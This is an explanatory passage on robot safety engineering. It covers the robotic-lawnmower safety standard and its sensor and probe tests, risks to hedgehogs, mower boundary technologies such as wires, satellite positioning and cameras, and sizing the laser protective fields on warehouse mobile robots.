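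People outside the industry care a good deal about this kind of responsibility, judging by *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes* (Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues, 2024). In four workshops, nine robotics experts and 16 members of the public imagined what could go wrong with a robot that loads a dishwasher. They came up with 44 failures and rated many of them from 1 to 5 for both probability and impact. Multiplying the two ratings gave a risk score of up to 25.

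The resulting taxonomy classifies failures by their consequences instead of their causes. A failure can do physical, emotional or financial harm, and the harm reduces trust in the robot or in the company behind it. Participants expected minor failures to put people off buying a robot, moderate ones to make owners more cautious, and the worst to make them get rid of it. By this scheme, the Newton family's accident did no physical harm but did considerable emotional and financial harm.

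A company refusing responsibility for mistakes scored 22.5. Danger to children or pets scored 15, compared with 8.8 for physical harm to the user, because participants thought children and animals were less predictable. These scores are opinions about an imaginary machine, and some come from a single workshop, so they are better evidence of what people fear than of how robots behave.

The participants blamed the user for only one of the 44 failures, in which someone leaves an object such as a phone near the dishwasher and the robot washes it. They gave this failure a score of 5, compared with 11.3 for the same sort of damage when they considered the robot at fault.

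## Blade-stop sensors in robotic lawnmowers and injuries to hedgehogs

A robotic lawnmower that fails to detect a bare foot can drive a spinning blade over it, so its safety standard covers in detail when the blade must stop.

The standard is IEC 60335-2-107, which IEC first published in 2012. IEC issued a second edition in 2017 and has amended it twice. The standard covers battery-powered mowers whose blades spin about a vertical axis, with batteries of up to 75 volts, along with their charging stations and other accessories. IEC aimed to address every significant hazard these mowers present when people use them as intended or misuse them in reasonably foreseeable ways. It did not consider environmental aspects other than noise.

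European countries use a modified version, EN 50636-2-107, which dates from 2015. In North America, CSA Group, a Canadian standards organisation, and the Outdoor Power Equipment Institute, an American trade body, based a joint standard on the IEC text and both its amendments (CSA Group, 2022). The tests for mowers are therefore much the same on both continents, though some details and dates differ.

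### What the sensors detect

Most modern push mowers stop the blade when the user lets go of the handle. A robotic lawnmower has no one holding a handle, so it has to rely on sensors instead. SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015), the Slovenian edition of the European standard, defines a robotic lawnmower as one that operates automatically and unattended, and it defines four kinds of sensor.

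The lift sensor detects when the whole mower leaves the ground, as when a child picks it up. The tilt sensor detects when the mower leans at or beyond a preset angle. CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the third amendment to the European standard, requires the blade to stop within two seconds after either sensor activates. The mower may then try to free itself, but only by moving in a different direction with the blade stopped.

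A tilt sensor can also help with steering. According to one mower's manual on ManualsLib, the mower turns or changes direction when the slope reaches 24 degrees.

The rollover sensor detects when the mower is upside down. By then the mower has normally passed the tilt angle that triggers a blade stop, so the blade should already be stopping, and the rollover sensor is presumably a backup.

The obstruction sensor mainly controls the wheels. In the 2015 definition, it detects contact with an obstruction, much like a robot vacuum's bumper. On contact, the mower must stop driving forward and move off in another direction so that the sensor clears within three seconds. The blade has to stop only if the sensor is still active after that. A mower can therefore touch a tree or a leg and drive away without its blade slowing down. The housing around the blade protects the leg during that contact.

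CENELEC does not require the sensor to work in a direction in which the mower travels no more than two machine lengths with the blade off. If the blade is running, the limit is the distance from the mower's edge to the blade. These exceptions probably exist so that a mower can back away from an obstacle without a second bumper at the rear.

A robotic mower may deliver no more than 5 joules of kinetic energy in a collision. It may push against an obstruction with up to 260 newtons of force for the first half-second and up to 130 newtons, about the weight of a two-year-old child, after that.

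Some mowers also have a sensor that slows them down before they hit anything. A manufacturer can rely on that sensor to meet the force limits only if it responds to an upright, rigid, non-metallic cylinder 70 mm across and 400 mm high. The cylinder must match the background in colour and the surroundings in temperature, so a sensor can't pass by detecting something bright or warm.

### Stopping by hand, at the boundary and after a fault

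When a robot vacuum caught the woman's hair in Changwon, she looked for the power switch while the machine kept running. A robotic mower must have a prominent stop button on top. SIST requires the button to be red and marked "STOP", and allows no other visible red control. CENELEC adds that it must be at least 35 mm across and work with a push of no more than 30 newtons. Restarting requires either two separate actions, a code of at least four characters, or several key presses in response to prompts, which should prevent anyone from restarting the mower by brushing against it.

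The blade must also stop within five seconds if the mower loses a signal it needs to recognise its working area. The mower may move no more than a metre from where it lost the signal. At 0.4 metres per second, it covers that metre in 2.5 seconds, so its blade could spin over one spot for another 2.5 seconds.

Testers repeat many of these checks while introducing faults into the electronics one at a time. With a fault present, the blade may take up to twice the normal time limit to stop. Someone must then restart it by hand, and the mower may permit only one attempt. Alternatively, the blade may still be turning after the doubled time if it has no more than 0.1 joules of rotational energy. The tester then repeats the test, and the blade must either stop within the normal limit or stay disabled until a qualified technician repairs the mower.

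The rotational energy of a blade is

*E* = ½*Iω*²

where *I* is its moment of inertia, which depends on how far its mass lies from the axis, and *ω* is its angular velocity in radians per second. Take an illustrative cutting disc with a moment of inertia of 0.001 kg·m², spinning at 2,400 revolutions per minute, or 251 radians per second. Its energy is ½ × 0.001 × 251², or about 32 joules. To get down to 0.1 joules it would have to slow to about 135 revolutions per minute.

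A 10 kg mower moving at 0.4 metres per second has a kinetic energy of 0.8 joules, about one-fortieth of the blade's energy in this example.

### How far a mower travels while the blade stops

Suppose a mower is moving at 0.4 metres per second when it rides up onto a low object and its lift sensor activates. If the wheels keep driving at that speed and the blade takes the full two seconds to stop, the mower travels 0.8 metres in that time, which is more than the length of many garden models.

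The distance from the mower's front edge to the circle that the blade tips trace, *D*, determines whether the blade reaches the object in that time. If *D* is 0.2 metres, after half a second the blade reaches the point where the front edge started, and it may keep turning for another second and a half. SIST counts stopping time from when the sensor activates, so any distance the mower covers before then, while it is still climbing, is additional. The two-second limit is much better suited to a person lifting the mower than to a mower running over someone.

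For an obstruction, CENELEC limits the time the wheels may take to stop:

*t* = *D*/*v*

where *v* is the mower's speed as it approaches. With the same figures, *t* is 0.5 seconds. Even if the mower kept its full speed until the last instant, it would travel only 0.2 metres, and the blade would just reach the place where the front edge made contact. A mower that braked evenly would stop in half that distance.

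| Speed | Distance covered in 2 s | Time for wheels to stop after contact (*D* = 0.2 m) | Heaviest mower within the 5 J limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m | 1.0 s | 250 kg |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m | 0.5 s | 63 kg |
| 0.6 m/s | 1.2 m | 0.33 s | 28 kg |

Most household mowers weigh far less than the figures in the last column, so at these speeds the energy limit hardly restricts them and the braking rule is the main constraint. A designer can allow more time for braking by setting the blade further back from the mower's edge, but it will then leave a wider strip of uncut grass along a wall.

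All of this depends on the obstruction sensor activating. If a foot slips under the front edge without pressing the sensor, only the housing can keep it away from the blade.

### Feet and fingers

CENELEC requires the housing to prevent feet from reaching the blade by accident, "so far as reasonably practicable". Testers check this with probes, which are artificial body parts of fixed shape and size. Between them, the probes make up a list of the bodies that the committees expected a mower to meet:

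- the foot of a standing adult, whose probe was already in the 2015 European standard;
- the foot of a standing child, which IEC added in 2017 and Europe adopted in CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2018);
- the foot of a kneeling child, which CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2020) added;
- a finger, for which there is a separate probe.

In the tests with the two standing-foot probes, the mower stays still on a hard, flat surface, with the blade at the worst-case cutting height. The tester pushes each probe towards the blade from all around the machine, first with the sole level and then at angles of up to 15 degrees. The tester stops when the horizontal force reaches 20 newtons, when the housing lifts or moves, or when the probe touches the blade's path. The mower fails if the probe enters that path.

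Twenty newtons is a gentle push, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. The test also ends when the housing lifts, so it doesn't cover a foot that pushes harder and raises the mower. Once the mower lifts, the person's safety depends on the sensors and on how quickly the blade stops.

A kneeling child is a harder case because the feet usually trail behind, low on the grass and out of the child's sight, and a mower could approach them from the rear. CENELEC therefore runs this test with the mower in automatic mode. The probe's sole has a set hardness, is about 3 mm thick, and must have a coefficient of friction within 10% of 0.6. Friction matters because a slippery foot might slide along in front of the mower, while one that gripped the surface might let the mower climb onto it.

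CENELEC does not cite an accident as the reason for adding either child probe. The probe for a kneeling child's foot came five years after the one for an adult's foot, although the risk to kneeling children was not new. Until 2018, a mower could meet the European standard without being tested with a child-sized foot.

### The British objection and later changes

According to the national foreword in BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015), the British committee voted against approving it as a European standard and was concerned that the 60-degree angle at which the lift sensor operates was "excessive". BSI, the British standards body, had to publish the standard anyway because it is a member of CENELEC.

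The foreword doesn't explain how the angle works. It could mean that a person could raise one end of the mower to 60 degrees before the lift sensor had to react. The raised end of a 60 cm mower would then be about 52 cm (60 × sin 60°) off the ground, leaving plenty of room for a hand or a foot. A tilt sensor with a smaller preset angle would activate sooner, which may be why other countries accepted the text. But if the tilt sensor failed, a lift sensor that reacted that late would provide little protection.

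BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2018) repeated the objection, but the 2020 edition left it out without giving a reason. The only amendment that took effect between the two editions, the one with the kneeling-child probe, didn't change the lift-sensor clause, and the angle stayed the same. The committee may have changed its mind or simply stopped repeating the objection.

The next amendment, in 2021, was much broader. CENELEC used it to bring in the major changes from IEC's second edition, and rewrote the rules on the stop button, the edge of the working area and the obstruction sensor. *EN 50636-2-107:2015*, an entry in the Czech database Information system Product regulation, indicates that manufacturers could still use the European standard without the 2021 amendment until 11 October 2023. The date matters commercially because a mower that meets the current harmonised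 standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

IEC's *Amendment 2* (2021) revised the obstruction-sensor rules again. CENELEC then drafted a fourth amendment, *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2024), to bring the revision into the European standard. The draft defines an obstruction sensor as a device that senses "a person or obstruction", with or without physical contact, whereas the 2015 definition mentioned only contact.

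Under the new definition, a camera could serve as the obstruction sensor, where previously it could only help a mower slow down before its bumper made contact. This could improve safety by preventing collisions altogether. But the mowers could also share a weakness of camera-equipped robot vacuums, which recognise the objects in their training data and may miss others.

### Hedgehogs at night

All the probes represent people, but hedgehogs also use lawns. When threatened, they tend to curl up and stay where they are, which gives them little protection from a mower.

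A hedgehog is less than half the height of the standard's 400 mm test cylinder, so a mower could pass the non-contact test with a sensor whose beam goes over a hedgehog's back.

A hedgehog is also light, so it offers little resistance when pushed. If the coefficient of friction between it and the grass is 0.5, a 700-gram hedgehog resists with 0.7 × 9.8 × 0.5, or about 3.4 newtons, and a 200-gram young one with about 1 newton. CENELEC limits how hard a mower may push, but an obstruction sensor that needed 20 newtons to activate would be well within those limits. A mower with such a sensor could push the hedgehog along or ride over it, just as the robot vacuum in the Tokyo tests pushed an electric heater across the floor.

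The Swedish manufacturer Husqvarna says in *Questions and answers about robotic mower safety* that its mowers drive for five seconds after leaving the charging station before the blades start, which gives small animals that were sheltering underneath a chance to get away.

The time of day matters as much as the animal's size. Hedgehogs are most active between dusk and dawn, and owners can have good reasons to mow at night, when nobody is using the lawn and children are asleep. Night mowing is therefore the safest schedule for children but the most dangerous for hedgehogs. The IEC did not have to weigh these risks against each other because it had left environmental aspects out of the standard.

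Researchers have tested how robotic mowers affect hedgehogs and scored the mowers on a safety index. By Husqvarna's account, they concluded that pivoting blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive significantly improve the score. Pivoting blades hang loosely from a disc and swing back when they hit something solid, and a skid plate sits between the disc and the ground. Husqvarna reports that its mowers performed well but gives no scores. It sells mowers with these features, so it has an interest in presenting the findings this way.

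Pivoting blades and skid plates could well make an injury less severe, but they neither help a mower detect a hedgehog nor stop the blade.

In 2026 Husqvarna launched a camera system that the company says lets its mowers identify and avoid objects on the lawn, even at night. A mower that did this reliably could safely run at any hour. But Husqvarna gives no figure for how often the camera detects a hedgehog, in daylight or in the dark. As protection for juvenile hedgehogs, the company cites the camera and a setting that parks the mower at night, but it offers no test results for animals of that size.

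A standard probe would make such claims easier to compare. The committees have already designed a model of a kneeling child's foot with a set hardness and grip, so they should be able to design a model hedgehog in adult and juvenile sizes. A tester could run each mower at it from several directions, in the light and in the dark.

Parking the mower at night doesn't depend on detecting hedgehogs. Husqvarna's wildlife setting keeps the mower parked from sunset to sunrise, but only some models have it, and the owner has to switch it on in the app. Owners of other models can set a daytime schedule, but in northern Europe a schedule that ends at 9 p.m. stops the mower in daylight in June and after dark by late September, so the owner has to remember to change it. A manufacturer could avoid this by making the sunset setting the default, and a public authority could require it.

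## Lawnmower boundaries: buried wire, satellite positioning and cameras

Few lawns have a wall on every side, so a robotic lawnmower needs another way to detect where its working area ends. The long-established method is an electric cable around the edge of the lawn. Newer mowers use satellite positioning, cameras or lidar instead. In February 2026, Husqvarna released wire-free models with cameras for small and medium gardens, and reported that over four million of its robotic mowers were installed worldwide (Husqvarna, 2026).

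### The wire loop

The cable forms a loop that begins and ends at the charging dock. According to *How the robotic mower works*, a chapter of one mower's manual, the dock sends a signal through the cable. The owner must also run the cable around anything inside the lawn that the mower should avoid, such as a pond or flower bed.

A current in a wire produces a magnetic field that circles the wire. For a long straight wire, the strength of the field is

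*B* = *μ*₀*I*/(2π*r*)

where *I* is the current in amperes, *r* is the distance from the wire in metres, and *μ*₀ is the magnetic constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷. A draft radio standard from the European telecommunications standards body, ETSI's *Short Range Devices (SRD); Inductive loop systems for robotic mowers* (2016), cites an industry maximum of 500 milliamperes. At 1 metre, that current gives a field of (4π × 10⁻⁷ × 0.5)/(2π × 1), or 100 nanotesla, which is also ETSI's figure.

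The Earth's magnetic field is roughly 500 times stronger than the boundary wire's, but it is steady, and the coils in the mower respond only to a changing field. The voltage in a coil depends on how fast the field changes, so doubling the signal's frequency doubles the voltage. ETSI takes 10 kHz as a typical frequency.

The direction of the field shows which side of the wire the mower is on, because at any instant the field points up on one side and down on the other. Suppose a coil lies flat in the mower, 10 cm above a wire that carries 500 milliamperes. When the coil is 10 cm inside the boundary, the vertical part of the field is 500 nanotesla, say upwards. It falls to zero directly over the wire and reaches 500 nanotesla downwards when the coil is 10 cm outside.

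The alternating current reverses the wire's magnetic field thousands of times a second, so the field's direction alone doesn't show whether the mower is inside the loop. The dock therefore sends pulses with a lopsided or coded pattern. Outside the loop, the mower's coil picks up the same pattern upside down, and the software can recognise the reversal.

One Honda mower has three sensors that detect the wire and can be set to overlap it by 20 to 45 cm. When a sensor reaches that distance, the mower stops, reverses and turns until all three sensors are inside again. If all three are outside, the blade and wheels stop. Some mowers rely on the strength of the wire's magnetic field. Toro's manual for a large mower used by professional contractors, *Turf Pro Series Robotic Mower*, describes a coil that detects the peak in field strength directly over the wire.

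### What happens when the wire fails

The boundary wire forms a single loop, so a cut at any point stops the current and removes the field along the whole wire. The mower has to stop when it loses the signal, whether from a cut wire or a power cut at the dock. In this respect, the wire is safer than a robot vacuum's infrared beacon, which stops blocking the doorway when its battery runs out. A light on Toro's dock blinks red if the wire may have been cut.

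A neighbour's boundary wire can interfere with a mower's own signal. ETSI's draft cites an industry rule that two installations should be at least 1 metre apart. At that distance, the neighbour's wire could still produce a field of 100 nanotesla at the edge of the lawn, even if the mower's own wire were cut. ETSI (2022) therefore requires two tests with an interfering signal present. The mower must detect the loss of its own signal, and it must detect when it crosses its own wire. ETSI allows some mowers to restart by themselves when the signal returns, while others need a person to restart them.

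A wire can also fail without stopping the mower. In the simplest case, a dog or a gardener pulls the cable out of place without breaking it, so the signal still works but the boundary is in the wrong place.

A less obvious fault can leave a pond or flower bed unprotected. The cable usually runs from the edge of the lawn to the pond, around it, and back alongside itself. The currents in the two parallel stretches flow in opposite directions, so their fields nearly cancel and the mower can drive over them. If the insulation wears through where they touch, most of the current crosses there and bypasses the pond. The mower still receives a normal signal from the outer loop as it drives towards the water. Toro's dock has a warning light for a wire that is too short, but the stated minimum is 200 metres, so losing a few metres around one pond might not trigger it.

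### Satellite positioning

A satellite boundary is a list of coordinates. Husqvarna has owners create one by driving the mower around the lawn with a phone app. Ordinary satellite positioning, as in a phone, is often wrong by several metres, so the mower uses a more precise method called real-time kinematic GNSS (RTK-GNSS), which Husqvarna says is typically accurate to within 5 cm. GNSS is the general name for GPS and similar satellite systems.

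Each satellite broadcasts a timed code. The receiver compares this code with its own copy to find how long the signal took to arrive, then multiplies that time by the speed of light to get the distance. Measurements from four satellites are enough to calculate a position and correct the receiver's clock. In the basic civilian GPS code, each element is about 293 metres long. A receiver that lines up the received code and its own copy to within 1% of an element measures the distance to within about 3 metres.

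The radio wave that carries the code, known as the carrier, allows a much finer measurement. The GPS L1 carrier has a frequency of 1,575.42 MHz, so its wavelength is

*λ* = *c*/*f* = 299,792,458/1,575,420,000 = 0.190 m

or about 19 cm. If the receiver measures the wave's phase, meaning how far it is through a cycle, to within 1%, it can measure changes in distance of about 2 mm. But every cycle looks the same. A phase of 0.3 could mean 0.3 of a wavelength, 1.3 wavelengths, or 0.3 plus any other whole number. The true number is over 100 million, because the satellite is more than 20,000 km away.

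The carrier measurement for one satellite, converted to metres, is

*L* = *ρ* + *λN* + *e*

where *ρ* is the true distance, *N* is the unknown whole number of cycles, and *e* is the combined error from clocks, the satellite's estimated orbit and the atmosphere. A reference station, which is a second receiver at a fixed point near the lawn, measures the same satellites and sends its data to the mower. Most of *e* is the same at both receivers, so subtracting one measurement from the other removes it. Subtracting again between pairs of satellites removes the errors of the two receivers' own clocks.

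The software then looks for a set of whole numbers that fits the signals from all the satellites. When it finds one that fits much better than the others, it has a fixed solution, which is usually accurate to a centimetre or two. Until then it has a float solution, in which it treats the unknown numbers as decimals. A float solution can be wrong by tens of centimetres or more, enough to put a mower in a flower bed.

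### Walls, trees and lost corrections

Satellite positioning works best under an open sky. Near a house, the mower may receive a signal that has bounced off a wall and travelled further than the direct one, an effect called multipath. If the reflection is weaker than the direct signal, it can shift the carrier measurement by up to a quarter of a wavelength, or about 5 cm. It can shift the code measurement by metres, which makes the whole numbers of wavelengths harder to find. The reference station's data can't correct this error because the station doesn't receive the same reflection.

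Leaves weaken the satellite signals, and the receiver may lose count of the signal cycles and have to work out the whole number of cycles again. An owner who maps the lawn in April may therefore find worse reception in June.

Tall hedges and walls also block signals from satellites low in the sky. Husqvarna's mowers can get through gaps as narrow as 1.2 metres, but the company says that a passage less than 4 metres wide between tall hedges or walls can make a satellite-guided mower stop. For an antenna 30 cm above the ground, midway between hedges 2 metres high, a 4-metre passage leaves the sky blocked up to about 40 degrees above the horizon on either side. In a 1.2-metre passage, the figure rises to about 71 degrees, leaving a narrow strip of sky overhead.

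The mower must also receive positioning corrections continuously. Toro says its system may need a Wi-Fi repeater to carry them across the site. Husqvarna says its wire-free mowers need a stable internet connection throughout the working area, and suggests walking around the lawn with a phone to check the Wi-Fi.

Mowers respond differently to poor satellite reception. Toro's mower stops and scans for a better connection, and triggers an alarm if the problem continues. Husqvarna's camera models can keep mowing without satellites if they still have a good enough estimate of their position and the camera can detect whether there is grass ahead. Continuing is more convenient, but the mower then relies partly on its camera to stay within the boundary.

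The worst case in satellite positioning is a wrong position that the receiver reports as a fixed solution. For example, the software may accept the wrong whole number of carrier cycles for a satellite, and an error of one cycle changes the measured distance to that satellite by 19 cm. Receivers that use two frequencies make this mistake less often.

Moving the reference station can cause a larger error. If someone knocks it 30 cm east and the system still uses its old coordinates, the entire boundary also moves 30 cm east. The mower still receives every signal and follows its map exactly, so the error may not trigger an alarm.

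### Cameras and lidar

A mower with a camera can find the edge of a lawn without coordinates. Its recognition software is trained on labelled photographs, as a robot vacuum's is, and classifies each part of the image as grass or something else. The mower drives only where the software detects grass.

Restricting a mower to what its camera recognises as grass is safer than teaching a robot vacuum to recognise pet waste, because the mower should stay away from anything it doesn't recognise, while the vacuum may drive over it. The mower's dangerous mistakes happen in places that look like grass but are out of bounds. A pond covered in duckweed is green and flat. A neighbour's lawn is grass, so a camera can't find the property line between two lawns without a fence or some other marker. A mower that refuses to cross fallen leaves or grass that has turned brown in a drought is mostly a nuisance.

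Even a small error rate matters because a mower reaches the edge of the lawn so often. If it reached the edge 200 times a day and the software missed it once in 1,000 times, the mower would leave the lawn about once every five days. Checking several images before each decision would help, but not if the same patch of duckweed looks like grass in all of them.

The software also has to estimate how far away the edge is, usually from how low it appears in the image. For a camera 25 cm above level ground, an edge 1.5 metres away is about 9.5 degrees below the horizontal. If the mower's nose dips by 1 degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the estimate is 1.68 metres, which is 18 cm too far. The same dip causes an error of only about 2 cm when the edge is half a metre away, so the estimate improves as the mower approaches. Husqvarna says its mowers analyse an image and react in less than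 a second. A mower moving at 0.4 metres per second could travel up to 40 cm in that time.

Dirt on the lens and heavy rain reduce the camera's performance. Husqvarna lets owners choose in the app whether the mower continues when visibility is limited. Its 400 series has an infrared camera for night work. The 300 series camera works only in daylight, so those mowers can still run at night, but without object avoidance or the camera's support for satellite positioning.

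Lidar works in the dark and can work under trees, where satellite positioning is weakest. The mower matches the distances to walls, trunks and fences against a stored map. The boundary is a line on that map, like a robot vacuum's no-go zone. A large open lawn may have too few fixed objects within range for a reliable match. Lidar also can't easily distinguish short grass from level paving by shape alone, so either the owner still has to mark the edge or the mower needs a camera as well.

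### Physical and software boundaries compared

| Boundary | What it physically is | How its loss is noticed | Who sets it | How it can be wrong without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | A cable carrying a current | The field disappears | Whoever lays the cable | The cable moves without breaking, or a short circuit bypasses a pond |
| Satellite coordinates | Nothing on the ground; the station and satellites provide the reference | Signals or corrections stop, or the estimated accuracy drops | Whoever drives the mower around the lawn or enters the points | The software accepts the wrong whole numbers, or someone moves the station |
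| Camera | The visible edge of the grass | The image is dark or blurred, or no grass is visible | The gardener, and the developers who train the software | Something beyond the edge looks like grass |
| Lidar map | Nothing at the edge; walls and trees provide the reference | The surroundings no longer match the map | Whoever marks the edge on the map | The software matches the surroundings to the wrong place |

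A buried wire is hard to move by accident, and anyone can check where it is by digging. The owner of a satellite-guided mower can change its boundary in minutes, for example when children put up a tent on the lawn, but visitors can't see where the boundary is.

Toro lets an installer combine the two methods by putting a wire around the whole site and defining smaller working zones inside it with satellite coordinates. If a zone is wrong, the wire should still stop the mower at the outer edge.

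### What the safety standard requires

The safety standard accepts boundaries without wires. IEC defines a perimeter delimiter as any device that defines the edge of the working area, and gives a wire only as an example. CENELEC also allows a "pre-programmed area", which would cover a list of satellite coordinates. With either kind of boundary, the mower may not cross it by more than its own length. If someone puts the mower down outside the working area, it may not operate more than 1 metre from the boundary unless a person is controlling it.

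A mower that loses a required signal must keep to the limits of 1 metre and five seconds described earlier. CENELEC doubles these limits to 2 metres and ten seconds when testers introduce an electronic fault. If someone changes a pre-programmed area, the mower must go through a restart procedure before it can work automatically. This rule does not apply to wires and other perimeter delimiters.

Under IEC's *Amendment 1* (2020), a mower that during setup drives itself around with its blade off is not in automatic mode. It can therefore explore a lawn before it has a boundary, much as a robot vacuum maps a home before it has any no-go zones.

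CENELEC's stopping rule works better when the signal is missing than when the position is wrong. Testers must check by measurement and a practical test that the mower stays in its area, but the clause sets no minimum positioning accuracy and requires no trial under trees or beside a wall. A mower could therefore pass on an open lawn and perform much worse in a narrow garden. The committees could add a trial near trees or walls, since IEC's *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026) is a draft of a new robotic-mower standard, and ISS's *EN 50636-2-107 Edition 2* (2024) records a project to align the European standard with the new machinery regulation.

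For now, manufacturers address the remaining risk partly by telling owners to leave a margin. Stiga requires a virtual boundary to be at least 1 metre from a pool or pond, or 1.5 metres if the water is at the end of a slope. The standard allows a mower to travel 1 metre after losing its signal, so a mower that lost its signal at the boundary could stop at the water's edge. With an electronic fault, the standard allows 2 metres, which would take the mower into the water.

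Toro is more cautious. It requires either a physical barrier, such as a low fence or a boundary wire, or a boundary at least 8 metres from any hazard. The mower would take eight seconds to cover that distance at its top speed of 3.6 km/h. That margin is practical on a sports ground, but on a lawn 20 metres square, it would leave only a 4-metre square to mow if applied on every side. Husqvarna advertises that its mowers go "never in the street or into a neighbour's garden", although the standard allows them to cross the boundary by up to a full machine length.

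### Tests and recalls

Wire-free mowers have done fairly well in recent tests, with exceptions. One of the eight mowers tested in the German DIY magazine selbst ist der Mann's *Robot mower tested* (2025) failed because of safety problems, according to a retailer's summary. The other seven scored 76 to 84 out of 100, and the Segway Navimow i105E scored highest. In the United States, Consumer Reports' *3 Best Robotic Lawn Mowers of 2026, Expert-Tested and Reviewed* (2026) praised its three choices for an excellent cut and ample safety features, but called setup only "(mostly) easy".

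These results are better than those from a 2024 test by the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest. *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (Jungfer, 2024) reports that no mower in that test was rated "good" or better overall, although three were rated "good" for mowing. The organisations used different tests, so the scores don't prove that mowers have improved. An overall score also doesn't show how often a mower crossed its boundary or how far it went, which matters to an owner with a pond.

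Recalls provide little evidence about boundaries either. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) notice *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022) covered about 1,400 mowers with batteries that could overheat. CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) covered about 2,700 docks that could short-circuit when damp. Both recalls were for fire hazards. A mower that briefly strays into a neighbour's garden is much less likely to lead to a recall, even if the same fault could send another mower into a pond.

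## Laser protective fields on warehouse mobile robots

Many warehouse robots have a laser scanner that monitors an area of floor ahead of them, called the protective field, and they stop if anything enters it. The field moves with the robot, unlike a robotic mower's boundary, which stays fixed around the lawn. Some of these robots weigh hundreds of kilograms when loaded, so they have to stop before they touch anyone, whereas a robot vacuum can safely bump into people.

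### How the scanner works

Inside the scanner, a rotating mirror sweeps a pulsed infrared beam around in a flat, horizontal plane. When a pulse hits something, some of the light comes back, and the scanner times the round trip. The distance is

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time taken. A pulse returns from an object 3 metres away after 20 nanoseconds, and a timing error of 1 nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm. The scanner combines each distance with the angle of the mirror to build an outline of its surroundings at one height.

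Magazine Industry USA reports that one scanner made by the German company Leuze has a 270-degree view and a maximum range of 8.25 metres, and that two of them can protect even a large vehicle on all sides. The beams spread out with distance. If a scanner measures every half degree, neighbouring beams are 1.7 cm apart at 2 metres and 7 cm apart at 8 metres, so a thin object far away could fall between them. Manufacturers therefore state a resolution, the size of the smallest object the scanner reliably detects within its protective field. SICK, another German manufacturer, considers 70 mm sufficient on a vehicle because it is fine enough to detect a leg.

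The installer draws the fields in software. Most robots have a warning field outside the protective field. According to Keyence's *Safety Laser Scanners*, an object in the warning field can trigger an alarm, while one in the protective field stops the vehicle. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* recommends using the warning field to slow the vehicle early, so that people rarely enter the protective field.

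A safety scanner also checks itself for faults and stops the robot if it finds one. Similarly, a robot vacuum turns away when the emitter in its cliff sensor fails.

### How long the field has to be

The protective field must be at least as long as the distance the robot needs to stop, plus a margin:

*S* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *Z*

Here *v* is the robot's speed and *t* is the combined response time of the scanner, controls and brakes, so the robot travels *vt* before it starts to slow down. The next term is the braking distance at a steady deceleration *a*. The margin *Z* allows for scanner measurement errors, worn brakes and similar problems.

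The table uses illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for *t*, 1 m/s² for *a* and 0.2 metres for *Z*.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Field length with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.05 m | 0.4 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.72 m | 1.5 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.13 m | 2.1 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 2.00 m | 3.2 m |

This formula leaves out the person's speed. SICK explains that its calculation assumes the person recognises the danger and stands still. The safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, is based on the same assumption. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues, 2023) quotes the 2020 edition, which requires a truck to stop before it or its load touches a stationary person. This requirement expressly excludes a person who steps into the truck's path or moves toward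 it.

When a scanner guards a fixed machine, engineers assume instead that the person is walking towards it. The formula in Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* multiplies the person's approach speed by the stopping time and then adds allowances. A common value for the approach speed is 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. The robot in the example takes 2 seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s, and in that time a person walking towards it would cover 3.2 metres. A field that allowed for this would need to be about 5.3 metres long instead of 2.1.

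With the 2.1-metre field, a person who kept walking would collide with the robot about 0.7 seconds after entering the field, while the robot was still moving at 1.3 m/s. Most people would stop or step aside, but someone walking backwards while pulling a trolley might not.

Warehouse operators have good reasons to want short fields. *How AGV protective fields influence productivity* explains that shorter fields let vehicles work closer together, need less clear space and stop less often for people nearby. A 5.3-metre field would make a robot stop for people who were in no danger, and the robot might hardly move in a busy aisle.

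### Switching between fields

A robot that always used its longest field could never get close to a shelf, so the scanner stores many fields and switches between them as the robot moves. The Leuze scanner can store 50 sets of four fields. Kollmorgen's *AGV safety* says that speed and steering angle determine the fields on vehicles with Kollmorgen's control system.

A robot needs a different protective field when it turns because it moves into the space to one side. If it kept using the field for driving straight ahead, it could stop for a rack it was about to turn away from and fail to detect a person standing on the inside of the bend.

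ISO also lets trucks select fields according to the size of the load. A wide load needs a wide field, and a heavy one may need a long field because the truck takes longer to stop. If a load reduces the example robot's deceleration from 1 to 0.6 m/s², the robot needs a 2.8-metre field at 1.5 m/s. If it still used the 2.1-metre field, it would hit a stationary person at about 0.8 m/s. A wet floor could also reduce deceleration, without changing anything the robot measures.

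An incorrect speed reading is more dangerous. Robots usually measure speed with encoders, which count the turns of a wheel or motor. If a faulty encoder reports 0.3 m/s when the robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s, the scanner selects the 0.4-metre field. The robot covers 0.75 metres before its brakes take effect, so it hits the person at full speed even though the scanner is working correctly. Designers can reduce this risk by fitting two encoders and stopping the robot when they disagree.

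### Narrow aisles and docking stations

When a robot enters a narrow aisle or docks at a conveyor, the racks or conveyor would fall inside its normal field and stop it. The robot therefore has to shrink the field or mute it, which means ignoring it for a while.

ISO 3691-4 makes up for the lost protection by limiting speed. The rules below are from the 2020 edition, as described by the German testing company TÜV Rheinland in *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) and by Pilz, which sells safety equipment, in *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021).

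| Clearance from walls and racks | Detection of people | Maximum speed | Type of zone |
|---|---|---|---|
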